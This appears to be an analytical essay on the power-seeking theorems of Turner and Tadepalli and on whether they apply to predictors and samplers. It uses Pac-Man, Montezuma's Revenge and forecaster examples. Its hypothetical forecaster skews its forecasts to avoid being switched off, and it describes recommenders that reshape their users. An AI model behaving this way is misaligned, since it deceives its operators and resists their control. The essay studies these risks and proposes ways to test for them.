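- *Anti-rational choice*, which is the minimizer's rule.
- *Boltzmann choice*, at any temperature above zero.
- *Best of k*, which draws k options uniformly at random and takes the best of them.
- *Satisficing*, with any threshold.
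- *Quantilizing*, which ranks the options by expected utility and draws at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution. The proposition covers only a uniform base distribution, in which every option is equally likely to begin with.

The paper proves the same result for each of these choice rules. If B contains n copies of A, then in every orbit at least n times as many members favour B as favour A. A copy is what A becomes when the outcomes are relabelled in a way that leaves the full set of available options unchanged.

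A quantilizer's choices range from careful to careless as q increases. With three equally likely outcomes and q = 1/3, it always takes the best outcome. With q = 1/2, it takes the best outcome two-thirds of the time and the second best one-third of the time, so Pac-Man survives with probability 1/3 when the ghost is worth most, 2/3 when it is in the middle, and 1 when it is worth least. Survival is again more likely than death in four of the six utility orderings and less likely in two. With q = 1, utility does not affect the choice, and Pac-Man survives two-thirds of the time in every ordering.

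Theorem A.13 extends the result to every rule whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the available options, including rules that favor neither high nor low utility. For example, if a rule chose the outcome with utility closest to 5, Pac-Man would still survive in four of the six orders.

The theorem works because such a rule depends on the options' utilities, not their labels. Suppose the rule gives the ghost a higher probability than the two fruits combined. If the ghost and the cherry swap utilities, the list of utilities stays the same, so they also swap probabilities. The fruits together are at least as likely as the cherry alone, so they are now more likely than the ghost.

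The theorem relaxes the assumption about how the agent chooses, but it still requires the sets to match, which is an assumption about the environment. Suppose the path to the right ends at two doors. One gives the cherry with probability 0.7 and the apple with probability 0.3, and the other has these probabilities reversed. There are two ways to survive and one way to die, but no relabelling turns certain death into a gamble between two fruits. Now assign utilities of 10, 9 and 0 to the ghost, the cherry and the apple in any order. If the ghost is worth 9, the better door has an expected utility of only 7, so a maximizer goes to the ghost. It also goes there if the ghost is worth 10, which means it chooses death in four of the six possible orders.

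### Rules that need no goal

These theorems can still apply to a system that doesn't choose the best option. The counting argument covers satisficers too, although a satisficer may be preferable to a maximizer in some situations because it doesn't push for the highest possible utility. Choosing more randomly can even increase the number of settings that favour survival. If the temperature of the Boltzmann chooser rises from 1 to 20, survival becomes more likely than death in all six orders, with a probability of about 0.58 even when the ghost is worth most.

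Some algorithms approach a retargetable rule step by step without ever reaching it. One example is value iteration, a standard method that repeatedly improves its estimates of each state's value, bringing them closer to the correct values. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture, but do not prove, that under mild conditions the tendency would still hold if such an algorithm were stopped after a long but finite time.

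The same breadth makes the definition a poor test for goals. A rule that ignores its parameter and picks the ghost, the cherry or the apple with equal probability has no goal, because it prefers no outcome to any other. But it meets the definition trivially, because it is never more likely to pick the ghost than a fruit, so the choice never needs reversing. It also makes survival more likely than death for every setting of the parameter.

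Another example is a rule whose parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6. Pac-Man dies if the number is 1 and survives otherwise. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers changes death into survival, so at least five times as many settings lead to survival. One could build this rule with a dial and a switch, and nothing in the device would represent or value the ghost or the fruits.

The rule that Turner and Tadepalli call "stubborn" always selects the ghost, so changing its parameter can't retarget it from death to survival. Among fixed rules, only those fixed on the smaller set fall outside the theorem. A rule that always selects the cherry is also unaffected by its parameter, but it meets the definition for the same trivial reason as the random chooser. So does a rule that tosses a fair coin between dying and surviving. For the coin-tossing rule, the theorem establishes only that at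 least as many settings favour survival as favour death, and both numbers are zero.

Showing that a system is retargetable in this formal sense therefore does not show that it pursues anything. One would also have to show that changing the parameter changes which outcome the system produces, and that this happens because the system responds to the value of those outcomes.

The random chooser has no goal, but it can bring about whichever outcome it randomly selects. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, which is very different from turning the steering wheel at random. In the full game, a Pac-Man that moves at random would probably soon run into a ghost. One that picks an ending at random and knows how to reach it would usually have to survive for a long time first, because most endings come late in the game. The tendency to survive comes from choosing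 among outcomes, and it can disappear when the individual moves are random instead.

### The first room of Montezuma's Revenge

The rules so far are simple enough to calculate by hand. Nobody can do this for a large learning algorithm, so Turner and Tadepalli use the definition to reason about such algorithms without computing their behaviour. They treat the entire training process as a choice rule. The targeting parameter θ is the reward function the designers supply, and p(A | θ) is the probability that training with it produces a policy that ends up in A. Retargetability is then a property of the training process, and power-seeking is a property of the resulting policy.

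Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an explorer collects treasure in a temple full of traps. The game was notoriously hard for learning algorithms because rewards are rare. The explorer starts in a room with a key and needs the key to get out.

In the model, the agent's first move is one of five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Five different rewards can be assigned to these actions in 120 ways, and down gets the highest reward in 24 of them. An agent that maximizes the reward of its first action therefore picks something other than down in the remaining 96, four times as many.

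A learner that starts with no information about the rewards shows the same ratio. It makes 100 trials, mostly repeating whichever action has yielded the best rewards so far and occasionally trying another at random. Afterwards it always takes the action it estimates to be best. If it tries a random action on 10 per cent of the trials, the paper's formula gives it at least a 92 per cent chance of settling on the best action, which is close enough to optimal for the same swaps to work.

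The paper next considers the screen after 1,000 steps. Many more screens are possible if the explorer has left the first room, because the surroundings, score and inventory can all differ. If a reward function can assign any number to any screen, an agent that maximizes the reward of the final screen leaves the room for most reward functions. The reward functions for which it leaves outnumber those for which it stays by at least a factor of the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down to a whole number.

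Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that most of those reward functions would look like random noise to a human, so they also analyse a more natural kind, which gives a fixed value to each key, sword, torch and amulet the explorer holds at the end. These functions have only four numbers to permute. An explorer who stays in the first room can finish with a key or with nothing. One who leaves can also finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. If the item values are positive, at least three times as many permutations favour leaving as favour staying. This partly answers the complaint that orbits consist mostly of reward functions that nobody would write down, although the analysis still gives every permutation equal weight.

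These results assume that the agent finds the best screen. In practice, a system trained by reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error from rewards, may not find it. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, scored zero in this game in published tests. Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never reached the key, since taking the key would have scored points.

Changing the values of the four items would not get DQN out of the first room. DQN receives a reward only when it acquires an item, and it never acquires one, so every reward during training is zero whatever the values are. Training therefore proceeds exactly as in the published tests, and the explorer stays in the first room under every permutation of the item values. Like the rule that always selects the ghost, DQN makes the same choice each time, but it does so because it lacks skill.

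An algorithm that can explore three more rooms can also finish with a sword, or with both a sword and a key. If it stays in the first room because the key is worth more than the sword, swapping the two values gives it a reason to leave. A fully competent version would leave whenever both items have positive value, because the two together are worth more than the key alone. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm designed for thorough exploration, to be even more retargetable because it can discover and return to many more parts of the game.

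### Does capability bring retargetability?

Based on this comparison, Turner and Tadepalli speculate that learning algorithms generally become more retargetable as they become more impressive. An algorithm that can only teach a robot to clean one room is less useful than one that can teach it whatever task the reward describes. In another of their examples, from the same game, the reward is 1 for the starting state and 0 for everything else, and any reasonable algorithm learns to stay put. If the end of the game has the reward of 1 instead, only a very capable algorithm learns to reach it.

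According to one argument from 2022, training an agent to complete a task was not yet dangerous because the agents of the time could not learn the complicated sequences of actions needed to stay active against their designers' wishes. On this view, incompetence prevented power-seeking, but it would not last. Turner's 2022 dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, adds that useful training processes are often retargetable, and that a greater share of parameter settings leads to power-seeking as the amount of power at stake grows.

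The speculation is plausible for systems that people train to carry out whatever task they choose, but the paper's evidence for it is thin. Turner and Tadepalli inferred how DQN and Go-Explore would respond to permuted rewards from published results and from what the two algorithms can explore, without training either one on those rewards. The argument also shows more clearly that capability is necessary for retargetability than that it is sufficient. An algorithm can't be retargeted to an outcome it can't reach, but a system that could reach every room might still ignore the parameter, for example because it is hard-coded to stay in the first room, and it would then be no more retargetable than DQN.

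Turner and Tadepalli note that reward changes a neural network during training, but that this doesn't guarantee the network will try to obtain reward in new situations. They speculate that highly capable agents may pursue goals represented inside the network, and that different reward functions would produce different internal goals. They compare this to altering a person's reward circuitry, which would presumably change what the person came to care about. If this is right, permuting the reward function would permute the goals to some extent. The theorem requires this to happen in a fairly regular way. Whether it does depends on training, and can't be determined by counting permutations.

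Even if it does, Thorstad's objection to treating permutations as equally likely still applies. Dropping the assumption of optimality widens the range of systems that the theorem covers, but it doesn't establish how likely each permutation is.

### The three exceptions

Turner and Tadepalli emphasize that their results don't prove that anyone will build AI systems that seek power over the world. They analysed only planning and reinforcement learning, though they say theorem 3.6 might also bear on networks trained in other ways. They also list three situations where the results don't apply or give no reason for concern.

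Self-preservation may be harmless if the system is aligned with human interests. A robot that makes maps, for example, should avoid being deactivated by accident, so it should stay away from cliffs. The theorem may correctly predict that the robot will preserve itself, and its owners would want it to. Turner and Tadepalli add that, when they wrote, nobody understood how to align highly intelligent agents.

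Another is that the system's decision-making isn't retargetable. DQN in the first room is an example, but only because it lacks skill, so a better algorithm might remove the exception. The stubborn rule ignores the parameter by design and would remain an exception however skilled the system became. But a rule fixed on seeking power would still be dangerous, even though the theorem doesn't apply to it.

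The exception most relevant to predictors is that a system may be retargetable over its actions but not over final outcomes. Suppose the explorer in Montezuma's Revenge will die unless it first moves down. If the parameter assigns rewards to the five moves, 96 of the 120 possible orderings of those rewards favour a different move, and the explorer dies. If the parameter instead assigns rewards to the situations the explorer can end up in, most orderings lead it to move down first, because most of those situations can only be reached by staying alive.

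The counting argument is valid in both cases, but it leads to opposite predictions about survival. In the first case the larger set consists of moves, and a larger set of moves doesn't make the explorer more powerful. Turner and Tadepalli consider this kind of retargetability less concerning but also less useful in practice. Someone who wants the treasure has to control where the explorer ends up, and choosing the first move doesn't achieve that.

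## Whether a predictor chooses among outcomes

The weather forecaster isn't given a reward function that we could permute, so to apply the theorem about retargetable choice rules to it, we have to decide what serves as the targeting parameter and what counts as an option. Anything we can permute can serve as the parameter, and the numbers that Turner and Tadepalli's proof compares for the two sets of options don't have to be probabilities.

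For a predictor, the parameter could be the training data, the query or the scoring rule. The options could be its outputs or the outcomes that follow from them.

### Data, queries and scoring rules

The program that always emits the most probable next word could use a language model that learned the probabilities for "rain", "snow" and "hail" from their frequencies in a collection of texts. If someone swapped "rain" and "hail" throughout the texts and trained the model again, the program would emit "hail" instead of "rain", provided that the learning algorithm treats all words alike.

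Of the six ways to assign the three frequencies to the three words, two make the program emit "hail" and four make it emit "rain" or "snow", as in the Pac-Man count. Any good predictor is highly retargetable over its outputs, because its forecasts have to change when the data change. But emitting "rain" or "snow" gives the program no more power than emitting "hail", so it falls under Turner and Tadepalli's exception for systems that are retargetable only over actions.

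Changing the query also changes the output. A forecaster that gives rain a probability of 0.7 gives a dry day 0.3. A query can also name an outcome that somebody wants. Suppose the owner of the robot in the hall asks how likely it is to reach the workshop through each door, and sends it through the likeliest one. If he later prefers the dock, he asks about the dock and picks the other door. The owner and the predictor together are retargetable over outcomes, so the theorem can cover the pair. But the predictor's estimate of where each door leads doesn't change when his preference does, so only the owner's choice responds to the value of the outcomes. Bengio and colleagues similarly accept that a system built around their predictor may be an agent even if the predictor is not.

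Some changes to the scoring rule, such as replacing log loss with squared error, do not change the best forecast. If it rains on 70 per cent of evenings, the best forecast is 0.7 under either rule. Doubling the weight on rainy evenings does change the best forecast, but neither change assigns a value to the forecast's effects.

### A forecast and an off switch

The options can also be real outcomes, such as whether the system keeps running. The following hypothetical example shows what the theorem proves in that case.

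A forecaster learns from plentiful data about one region, where the frequency of rain is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and it reports the true frequency. Lenient operators switch it off only if it forecasts 0.1, while strict operators switch it off unless it forecasts 0.9.

| True frequency | Forecast | With lenient operators | With strict operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | off | off |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | on | off |
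| 0.9 | 0.9 | on | on |

With lenient operators, two of the three data settings lead to continued operation. The theorem's conditions hold because swapping 0.1 with 0.5 turns the one setting that leads to shutdown into one that doesn't, and swapping 0.1 with 0.9 turns it into the other. The framework does not exclude this application, because the operators can count as part of the environment.

With strict operators, every forecast is the same as before, but only one of the three settings leads to continued operation and the other two lead to shutdown. Since only the operators changed, the apparent tendency to stay on came entirely from them. The theorem holds equally well with the two sets exchanged.

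A system that chose among outcomes would have changed its output. Suppose its goal is to keep running, and among the three possible reports it picks the most accurate one that achieves this. With lenient operators, it reports 0.5 when the true frequency is 0.1 and reports the true frequency otherwise. With strict operators, it always reports 0.9. It stays on in all six cases, but its forecasts are less accurate. Averaged over the three settings, the honest forecaster has a log loss of 0.45 with either set of operators, while the system that aims to keep running has a loss of 0.57 with lenient operators and 1.20 with strict ones.

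This suggests testing a system by keeping the data and the query fixed, changing what people will do with the answer, and checking whether the answer changes. The system must have information about the change, because without it even a system that chose answers to keep itself running couldn't adapt. The query must also be about something the operators don't affect. If the query is whether the system will still be running tomorrow, an accurate answer depends on what the operators will do.

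The result is different if the training score also rewards a particular outcome. Suppose the score is a bonus of 1, given only if the forecaster is still on the next morning, minus the log loss. The operators are strict and the true frequency is 0.5. Reporting 0.9 instead of 0.5 raises the expected log loss by 0.51 but earns the bonus, so the best-scoring report is 0.9. If the developers instead give the bonus when the forecaster is off, the best-scoring report is 0.5 and the operators switch it off. The data and the query are the same in both cases, but moving the bonus changes which outcome the best-scoring forecaster brings about, which is the kind of retargetability that makes the counting argument worrying.

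### From no preference to no theorem

It is tempting to argue that a predictor has no preference over outcomes, so the theorems don't apply to it. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. The theorems give a reason to expect power-seeking only from a system whose output would respond to a change in the values of outcomes.
2. A predictor's output depends only on its data, its prior assumptions and the query.
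3. None of these attaches a value to what happens after the predictor releases its output.

If all three are true, permuting the values of outcomes does not change the output, and the theorems give no reason to expect a predictor to seek power.

The theorem can still formally cover the forecaster, depending on its operators. Suppose the targeting parameter is a reward function over being on and being off, and the forecaster's predictions don't depend on it. If the true frequency is 0.5 and the operators are lenient, the forecaster stays on for every reward function, so it meets the definition of retargetability in the same trivial way as the random Pac-Man. If the operators are strict, they switch it off for every reward function, and it doesn't meet the definition. Neither result is evidence about the forecaster's aims.

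A count over data can also support a prediction that a forecaster will stay on, so someone might reject the first premise. If most regions have weather that leads lenient operators to leave the forecaster on, it will probably stay on. That prediction is sound, but it relies on knowing the weather and the operators. It gives no reason to expect the forecaster to resist if the operators decide to switch it off anyway.

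The second premise is true by definition for an exact Bayesian posterior, but it is an empirical claim for a trained neural network. Training could in principle produce weights that make the network's output respond to something else, including what the operators are likely to do.

Whether the third premise is true depends on the developers. It is false if they reward the predictor for staying on. A record in the data that somebody wants a certain outcome doesn't make the premise false by itself, because a predictor can treat the record as evidence about that person.

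### Consequence-invariant training

Bengio and colleagues try to secure the third premise with a constraint on training called *consequence-invariant training*. Stated informally, the training objective, the rule for updating the network, and the rule for choosing among its saved versions may not reward, penalize, rank or select a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired consequences of releasing its answers.

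The bonus for staying on violates this requirement, and so does keeping whichever version makes the fewest errors after release. Training may still include questions about consequences. For example, a predictor can lose points for answering incorrectly whether strict operators would switch it off after a forecast of 0.5, but not for being switched off.

The formal version uses relabellings of the future. A permitted relabelling σ exchanges possible futures, leaves the past alone, and preserves the probabilities that the prior assigns. Write σQ for the predictor that answers each question as Q would answer the relabelled question. A training process is consequence-invariant if, for every permitted relabelling,

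ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁)

where ν is the probability that one update turns the earlier predictor into the later one. The training objective must also give Q and σQ the same score.

Suppose two predictors are equally accurate, but releasing one makes a certain future more likely, and releasing the other makes a different future with the same prior probability more likely. An objective that scores the first predictor higher because of the future it brings about would have to reverse its ranking if the two futures changed places, which an invariant objective can't do. Bengio and colleagues present this argument informally and leave the exact relationship between the two versions of the requirement to future work.

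The power-seeking theorems also rely on permutations, but they apply to an agent whose behaviour changes when two outcomes exchange values, whereas consequence-invariance requires training to be unaffected when two futures change places. Consequence-invariance also permits a much more limited set of exchanges than the theorems do. For example, if past records make it 90 per cent likely that the operators will leave the system on, it does not permit a relabelling that only swaps "on" and "off".

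In the example with the switch, the conclusion therefore depends mostly on the informal requirement. Suppose two training runs use the same dataset, but one forecaster will go to lenient operators and the other to strict operators. If nothing in training depends on what the operators will do with the forecasts, both runs are equally likely to produce any given forecaster. The training process is then as insensitive to consequences as the honest forecaster in the table.

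Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior is consequence-invariant, which is weaker than proving that the trained predictor is. They call it "too much to hope for" that a predictor will be consequence-invariant throughout training. A network with random initial weights will almost certainly make lopsided errors, and training that ignores consequences could still happen to produce a network that outputs 0.9 whenever its input mentions strict operators. The paper's bound on the probability of dangerous predictors is meant to address this possibility, under further assumptions. Invariance also does not imply accuracy, since a forecaster that answers 0.5 to every question is invariant.

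Accuracy doesn't imply invariance either, because some forecasts are self-fulfilling. In one of the paper's examples, a value moves one step left or right along a number line, and the probability of a step to the right equals the released forecast, within limits of 0.25 and 0.75. Every forecast within those limits is accurate, so a forecaster could steer the value towards 5 by forecasting 0.75 when it is below 5 and 0.25 when it is above 5.

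If the prior treats left and right as mirror images, an invariant predictor can't steer towards 5. Steering towards 5 requires a push to the right at both position 3 and position −3, but any push to the right at 3 must come with an equal push to the left at −3. An invariant predictor could still steer towards 0, because the pushes needed on either side mirror each other. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and note that the protection depends on how many suitable symmetries there are.

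In the paper's design, the predictor estimates what would happen if a particular forecast were released, and separate code decides which forecast to release. When several forecasts would each come true if released, that code chooses among outcomes. The paper requires the code's criteria to be explicit and open to audit. The theorems could apply to this part of the system, depending on how its choices respond to the criteria.

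### Goal agnosticism

The pseudonymous forum writer porby reached a similar position by thinking about language models. In *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?* (2023), porby calls a system *goal agnostic* if it has no unconditional preferences about the state of the outside world and if a random sample of its behaviour has a negligible chance of being a dangerously capable optimizer that resists correction. "Unconditional" matters because a language model can imitate a chess player who wants to win, but will produce losing moves if those fit the text.

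Theorems about utility do not necessarily cover predictors, even though any behaviour can be described as maximizing some utility function. *One path to coherence*, another of porby's posts, accepts that an ideal predictor maximizes a utility function, but one defined over its own outputs given its inputs. In the extreme case described in *Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow*, the utility function directly specifies the output for every input. Permuting its values changes which outputs the system produces, so the predictor is again retargetable over outputs, but it still has no reason to prefer one future to another.

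In the comments on the *FAQ*, porby distinguished a system that performs Bayesian inference from one that wants to perform it. The second might try to do as much inference as possible and, in the extreme, use up the universe. A commenter asked how anyone could tell them apart if the second always behaved like the first. Porby replied that a system is goal agnostic if it behaves that way in all circumstances, however it works inside. Goal agnosticism is therefore a claim about how the system would behave in every situation it might meet, which is far more than anyone can test.

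Porby expects prediction training to produce such systems because misplaced preferences cause bad predictions. Suppose a model learns to predict both ordinary chess and antichess, in which players try to lose their pieces. If a preference for losing pieces affects its predictions of ordinary chess, its prediction loss rises and training weakens that preference in ordinary games. The preference remains only as a response to antichess. As the data come to include more kinds of people, programs and physical records, fewer preferences could fit all of them.

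This is a good argument against preferences that make predictions worse during training, but a weaker one against preferences that don't affect any prediction in the training data. Porby thinks such preferences could exist but would be very hard for ordinary training to reach.

Goal agnosticism also doesn't make a system safe. The *FAQ* describes a hypothetical machine with a switch between InertBot, which does nothing, and DevilBot, which tries to cause the worst possible outcomes. The machine has no unconditional preferences, but it is extremely dangerous when someone switches it to DevilBot. This is why the definition also requires dangerous behaviour to be rare in a random sample, although a person can still look for it. One critic told porby that the approach didn't protect against the temptation to give a goal-agnostic system goals. Another commenter worried that a very capable system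 with no goals could do irreversible damage by accident, because it would have no motive of its own to check the effects of its actions.

### Making later text easier to predict

Participants in one forum discussion disagreed about whether predicting text one token at a time gives a language model a reason to make later tokens easier to predict. One suggested that a sufficiently creative model might seize all the computing power it could find to predict better. Another replied that developers had optimized language models for next-token prediction, but that the models didn't necessarily optimize for it themselves. On this view, a model would not act to make future tokens more predictable.

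A critic of that reply pointed to recommender systems, whose objective also looks short-sighted because they predict which recommendation a user will click on. But they could do better by changing users' preferences to make clicks more predictable, and simulations have shown this incentive. The critic admitted that the real-world evidence was thin. A study of YouTube found no radicalization spiral, although the researchers hadn't logged in, which may have reduced personalization. The critic also argued that a superintelligent language model could lower its loss by persuading people to train it with more data and computing power.

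The other side replied that, during training, a language model's predictions don't influence the text it sees next. In a similar but more detailed argument, Porby says that a language model could make later predictions easier only by distorting an earlier one. In ordinary training, that distortion raises the loss on the earlier token, and no later gain offsets it.

Suppose the next word is equally likely to be "fine" or "odd", and the text that follows has a loss of 0.1 after "fine" and 2 after "odd". If the model gives "fine" a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5, its expected loss on that word rises from 0.69 to 1.20. The later loss still averages 1.05, because the rest of the text is already written. Training therefore pushes the probability back towards 0.5.

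Suppose instead that the model writes the text itself by drawing words from its own predictions, and its score covers the whole passage. Misjudging how often people write "fine" still adds 0.51 to its loss. But the model now writes "fine" 90 per cent of the time, so the average later loss falls from 1.05 to 0.29. This reduction of 0.76 is larger than the 0.51 increase, so training favours the distortion. Porby makes the same contrast with a reward for the number of correct predictions over a whole episode, which would permit a system to develop a desire to predict well.

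The important question is whether an output's score depends on what the output goes on to cause, not whether training uses reinforcement learning. *Instrumentality makes agents agenty* points out that reinforcement learning with a reward that imitates the usual prediction loss should produce an equivalent predictor in the limit. *Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow* says that ordinary prediction training leaves no gap between an output and its evaluation.

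Forecasts can change what they forecast when people act on them. A published warning that a bank may fail can start a run on the bank. But this influence affects training only if its results feed back into the scores. Suppose a company releases ten versions of a recommender, waits a year, and keeps the version that predicted clicks best. A version that made its users more predictable can beat one that modeled them equally well without changing their behavior. The scoring rule then assigns values to outcomes, and changing those values can change which version the company keeps, so the predictor is no longer exempt. The critic's persuasive language model would likewise lose its exemption only if its success at gaining more data and computing power affected which model the developers trained further. Bengio and colleagues forbid such selection, but they allow later observations to be added to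 the dataset for a new training run. The new predictor may then learn that the bank failed after the warning, as long as nothing in its training rewards it for causing the next failure.

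## Samplers and the distribution they draw from

A forecaster can just publish its probabilities, but a language model that writes text has to use them to choose words, usually by drawing each one at random. A sampler's *base distribution* is the distribution it draws from before anyone adds a reward, a condition or a filter. A language model learns its base distribution from its training texts. One possible argument that the power-seeking theorems can't apply to such a system is that it only samples.

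Suppose Pac-Man's sampler picks the ghost with probability 0.98 and each of the two fruits with probability 0.01, and takes no reward as an input. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes, and Pac-Man dies in 98 per cent of games under all of them. This sampler can't be retargeted from death to survival, so the theorem doesn't cover it. If the base distribution instead gives the ghost 0.02 and each fruit 0.49, he survives in 98 per cent of games under all six assignments. That sampler is retargetable only in the trivial sense that it never favours death, and the theorem's conclusion about it already follows from the base distribution alone.

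### Random moves and random destinations

This sampler draws an ending, whereas most real samplers draw small outputs, such as moves or words, and the ending follows from them. The difference can be very large. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate it by comparing a random destination with a randomly turned steering wheel.

Suppose Pac-Man walks down a corridor with ten junctions. At each junction, one door leads onward and the other leads to a ghost. Beyond the last junction is a room with 90 fruits, and the game ends when he eats one. The game has 100 possible endings, ten with a ghost and 90 with a fruit. If a sampler picks one of these endings at random and then steers Pac-Man to it, he survives 90 per cent of the time. If it instead picks a door at random at each junction, he survives only when it picks the onward door ten times in a row, which happens about once in 1,024 games.

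A sampler that draws one door at a time can avoid an early death if its base distribution favours the right doors. If it learned from players who pick the right door 99 per cent of the time, it survives in about 90 per cent of games. If those players were right only 90 per cent of the time, it survives in 35 per cent. Language models similarly draw one token at a time from probabilities learned from people who mostly knew what they were trying to write, so their outputs have direction even though they are sampled at random.

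### Adding a reward

The Boltzmann chooser in the earlier Pac-Man table started from equal probabilities. A sampler with an uneven base distribution can respond to utility in a similar way, by giving each outcome x a probability proportional to

base(x) × e^(u(x)/T)

Here u(x) is the utility of the outcome and T is the temperature. When T is very high, the exponential is close to 1 for every outcome, so the sampler behaves almost as it would without a reward.

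Turner and Tadepalli don't work out this case, so these figures are a new calculation based on their example. The base probabilities are 0.98 for the ghost and 0.01 for each fruit. Because the two fruits have the same base probability, Pac-Man's chance of survival depends only on which of the three utilities the ghost receives.

| Probability of survival | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
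| Ghost worth 10 (two orders) | 0.00007 | 0.0009 | 0.005 |
| Ghost worth 5 (two orders) | 0.602 | 0.111 | 0.031 |
| Ghost worth 0 (two orders) | 0.996 | 0.621 | 0.093 |
| Orders in which survival is likelier than death | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| The same count with equal base probabilities | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The number of orders favouring survival falls from four to two at a temperature of about 1.09, and from two to zero at about 2.23. At T = 2, twice as many orders favour death as survival, the reverse of the usual result. The average probability of survival over the six orders also falls, from 53 per cent at T = 1 to 24 per cent at T = 2 and 4 per cent at T = 5. With equal base probabilities, it is two-thirds at every temperature.

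Multiplying by a base probability has the same effect as adding T times its logarithm to the utility. The ghost starts out 98 times as likely as either fruit, and the logarithm of 98 is about 4.58, so the ghost gets an advantage of 4.58 × T units of utility. At T = 1, a ghost with utility 5 counts as 9.58, just below a fruit with utility 10, so the fruit is more likely. At T = 2, the advantage is 9.17, and a fruit is more likely than the ghost only if the ghost's own utility is 0. At T = 5, the advantage is 22.9, so the ghost is more likely than either fruit under every ordering of the utilities.

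### Why the theorem doesn't cover this sampler

Theorem A.13 covers rules whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the options. This sampler's choices also depend on the base distribution, which does not change when the utilities do. Suppose that at T = 2 the ghost is worth 5, the cherry 10 and the apple 0, so that Pac-Man dies with probability 0.89. If the base probabilities were equal, swapping the utilities of the ghost and the cherry would also swap their probabilities. Here the ghost keeps its base probability of 0.98 and now has the highest utility, so the swap raises the probability of death to 0.999.

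Shuffling the base probabilities together with the utilities would restore the theorem. Whichever outcome received the ghost's utility would also receive its base probability of 0.98, and at least twice as many settings would favour survival as death. But this counts samplers with different base distributions as well as different utilities, so it helps little in predicting a particular sampler whose training data have already determined its base distribution.

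In Proposition A.11, Turner and Tadepalli avoid the problem for best-of-k sampling and quantilizing by assuming uniform draws. With the uneven base distribution, the results depend on how strongly each rule selects.

For best of k, if the ghost is worth 0, Pac-Man dies only when all k draws are ghosts, so survival is more likely than death once k reaches 35. If the ghost is worth 5, he survives only if the draws include the better fruit (or, improbably, are all the worse fruit), and survival becomes more likely than death at 69 draws. Survival is therefore more likely in none of the six orders for k up to 34, in two for k from 35 to 68, and in four for k of 69 or more. The quantilizer similarly makes survival more likely in four orders if it draws from less than the top 2 per cent of the base distribution, in two orders between 2 and 4 per cent, and in none above 4 per cent.

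Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that their result for quantilizers extends to uneven base distributions in which every option in the larger set is at least as likely as every option in the smaller one. A base distribution that gives the ghost a probability of 0.02 and each fruit 0.49 meets this condition, but one that gives the ghost 0.98 does not.

Staying close to a base distribution can therefore cancel the tendency the theorem describes, if the base distribution favours the smaller set strongly enough. Stronger selection brings the tendency back. At T = 1, or with 69 draws, the count is the same as for a maximizer, even though every outcome is still drawn at random.

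### Conditioning on success

A sampler can respond to utilities even if no one describes it as maximizing a reward. In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) shows how to turn a decision problem into a question about probabilities. He adds a yes-or-no variable to each step that represents whether the step was optimal, and sets the probability of "yes" to e raised to the power of the step's reward. (Rewards must be zero or less, which can be arranged by subtracting a constant.) He then assumes every answer was "yes" and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each history. The new probability is proportional to the original probability times e raised to the power of the history's total reward.

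In the Pac-Man example at T = 1, subtracting 10 from each utility turns 10, 5 and 0 into 0, −5 and −10. The probabilities of "yes" are then 1, 0.0067 and 0.000045. If the cherry has the highest utility and the ghost the middle one, Bayes' rule gives products of 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 for the cherry and 0.98 × 0.0067 = 0.0066 for the ghost. The apple's product is negligible, so rescaling gives the cherry a probability of 0.602, as in the table. Asking what Pac-Man probably did, given that he succeeded, gives the same answer as adding a reward to the sampler. Levine also notes that uneven starting probabilities can become part of the reward, just as the ghost's base probability became a head start.

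A filter can do the same job. In a simulation of the corridor, the sampler picks doors at random, and the filter discards every run that ends with a ghost. Pac-Man then carries out the first run that ends with a fruit. Finding that run takes 1,024 attempts on average, and he always survives. If the filter instead keeps only the runs that end with the ghost at the third junction, he always goes there. The sampler still picks doors at random, but together with the filter it selects an outcome, and the owner can retarget the pair by changing the definition of success.

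Conditioning differs from ordinary planning when outcomes depend on chance. Levine warns that the basic version of his method produces risk-seeking behaviour. Suppose one action gives a certain reward of 5, while another gives 10 with a probability of 1 per cent and 0 otherwise. The gamble has an expected reward of 0.1. But the method weights the safe action by e⁵, or about 148, and the gamble by 0.01 × e¹⁰ + 0.99, or about 221, so it picks the gamble 60 per cent of the time. A Boltzmann chooser that used expected reward would pick the safe action more than 99 per cent of the time.

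This happens because supposing success changes the probability of good luck as well as of good actions. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. If we learn that we will discover buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we should infer that the treasure was already there yesterday. Supposing a discovery can therefore change our beliefs about where treasure is without our learning how to search for it. Levine avoids the excessive optimism with a variational method, which adjusts the actions but leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged.

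The optimistic version doesn't fit theorem A.13 as stated, because it depends on the average of e raised to the utility instead of on expected utility. If the base distribution is uniform, but not if it is uneven, we can easily fix this by replacing each utility with its exponential. The rule then depends only on expected values, and shuffling the new numbers is equivalent to shuffling the old ones, so the count still favours the larger set when that set contains the required copies.

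Learned samplers also have a practical limit, since they can condition reliably only on successes that their data contain or that they can extrapolate to. A dataset of 500 random runs through the corridor would have a 61 per cent chance of containing no survivors. One research team tested the Decision Transformer, a network that generates actions to match a requested score, on simulated movement tasks. When trained on random behaviour, it performed only 4 per cent as well as when trained on expert data.

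### Reward training as inference

The formula also describes the ideal result of a common way of training language models. Developers first train a reward model to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. They then train the language model to score well, while penalizing it for moving away from its original distribution. The penalty uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities, taken over outputs drawn from the new distribution. If the penalty has weight β, the objective is

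average reward − β × KL(new distribution, base distribution)

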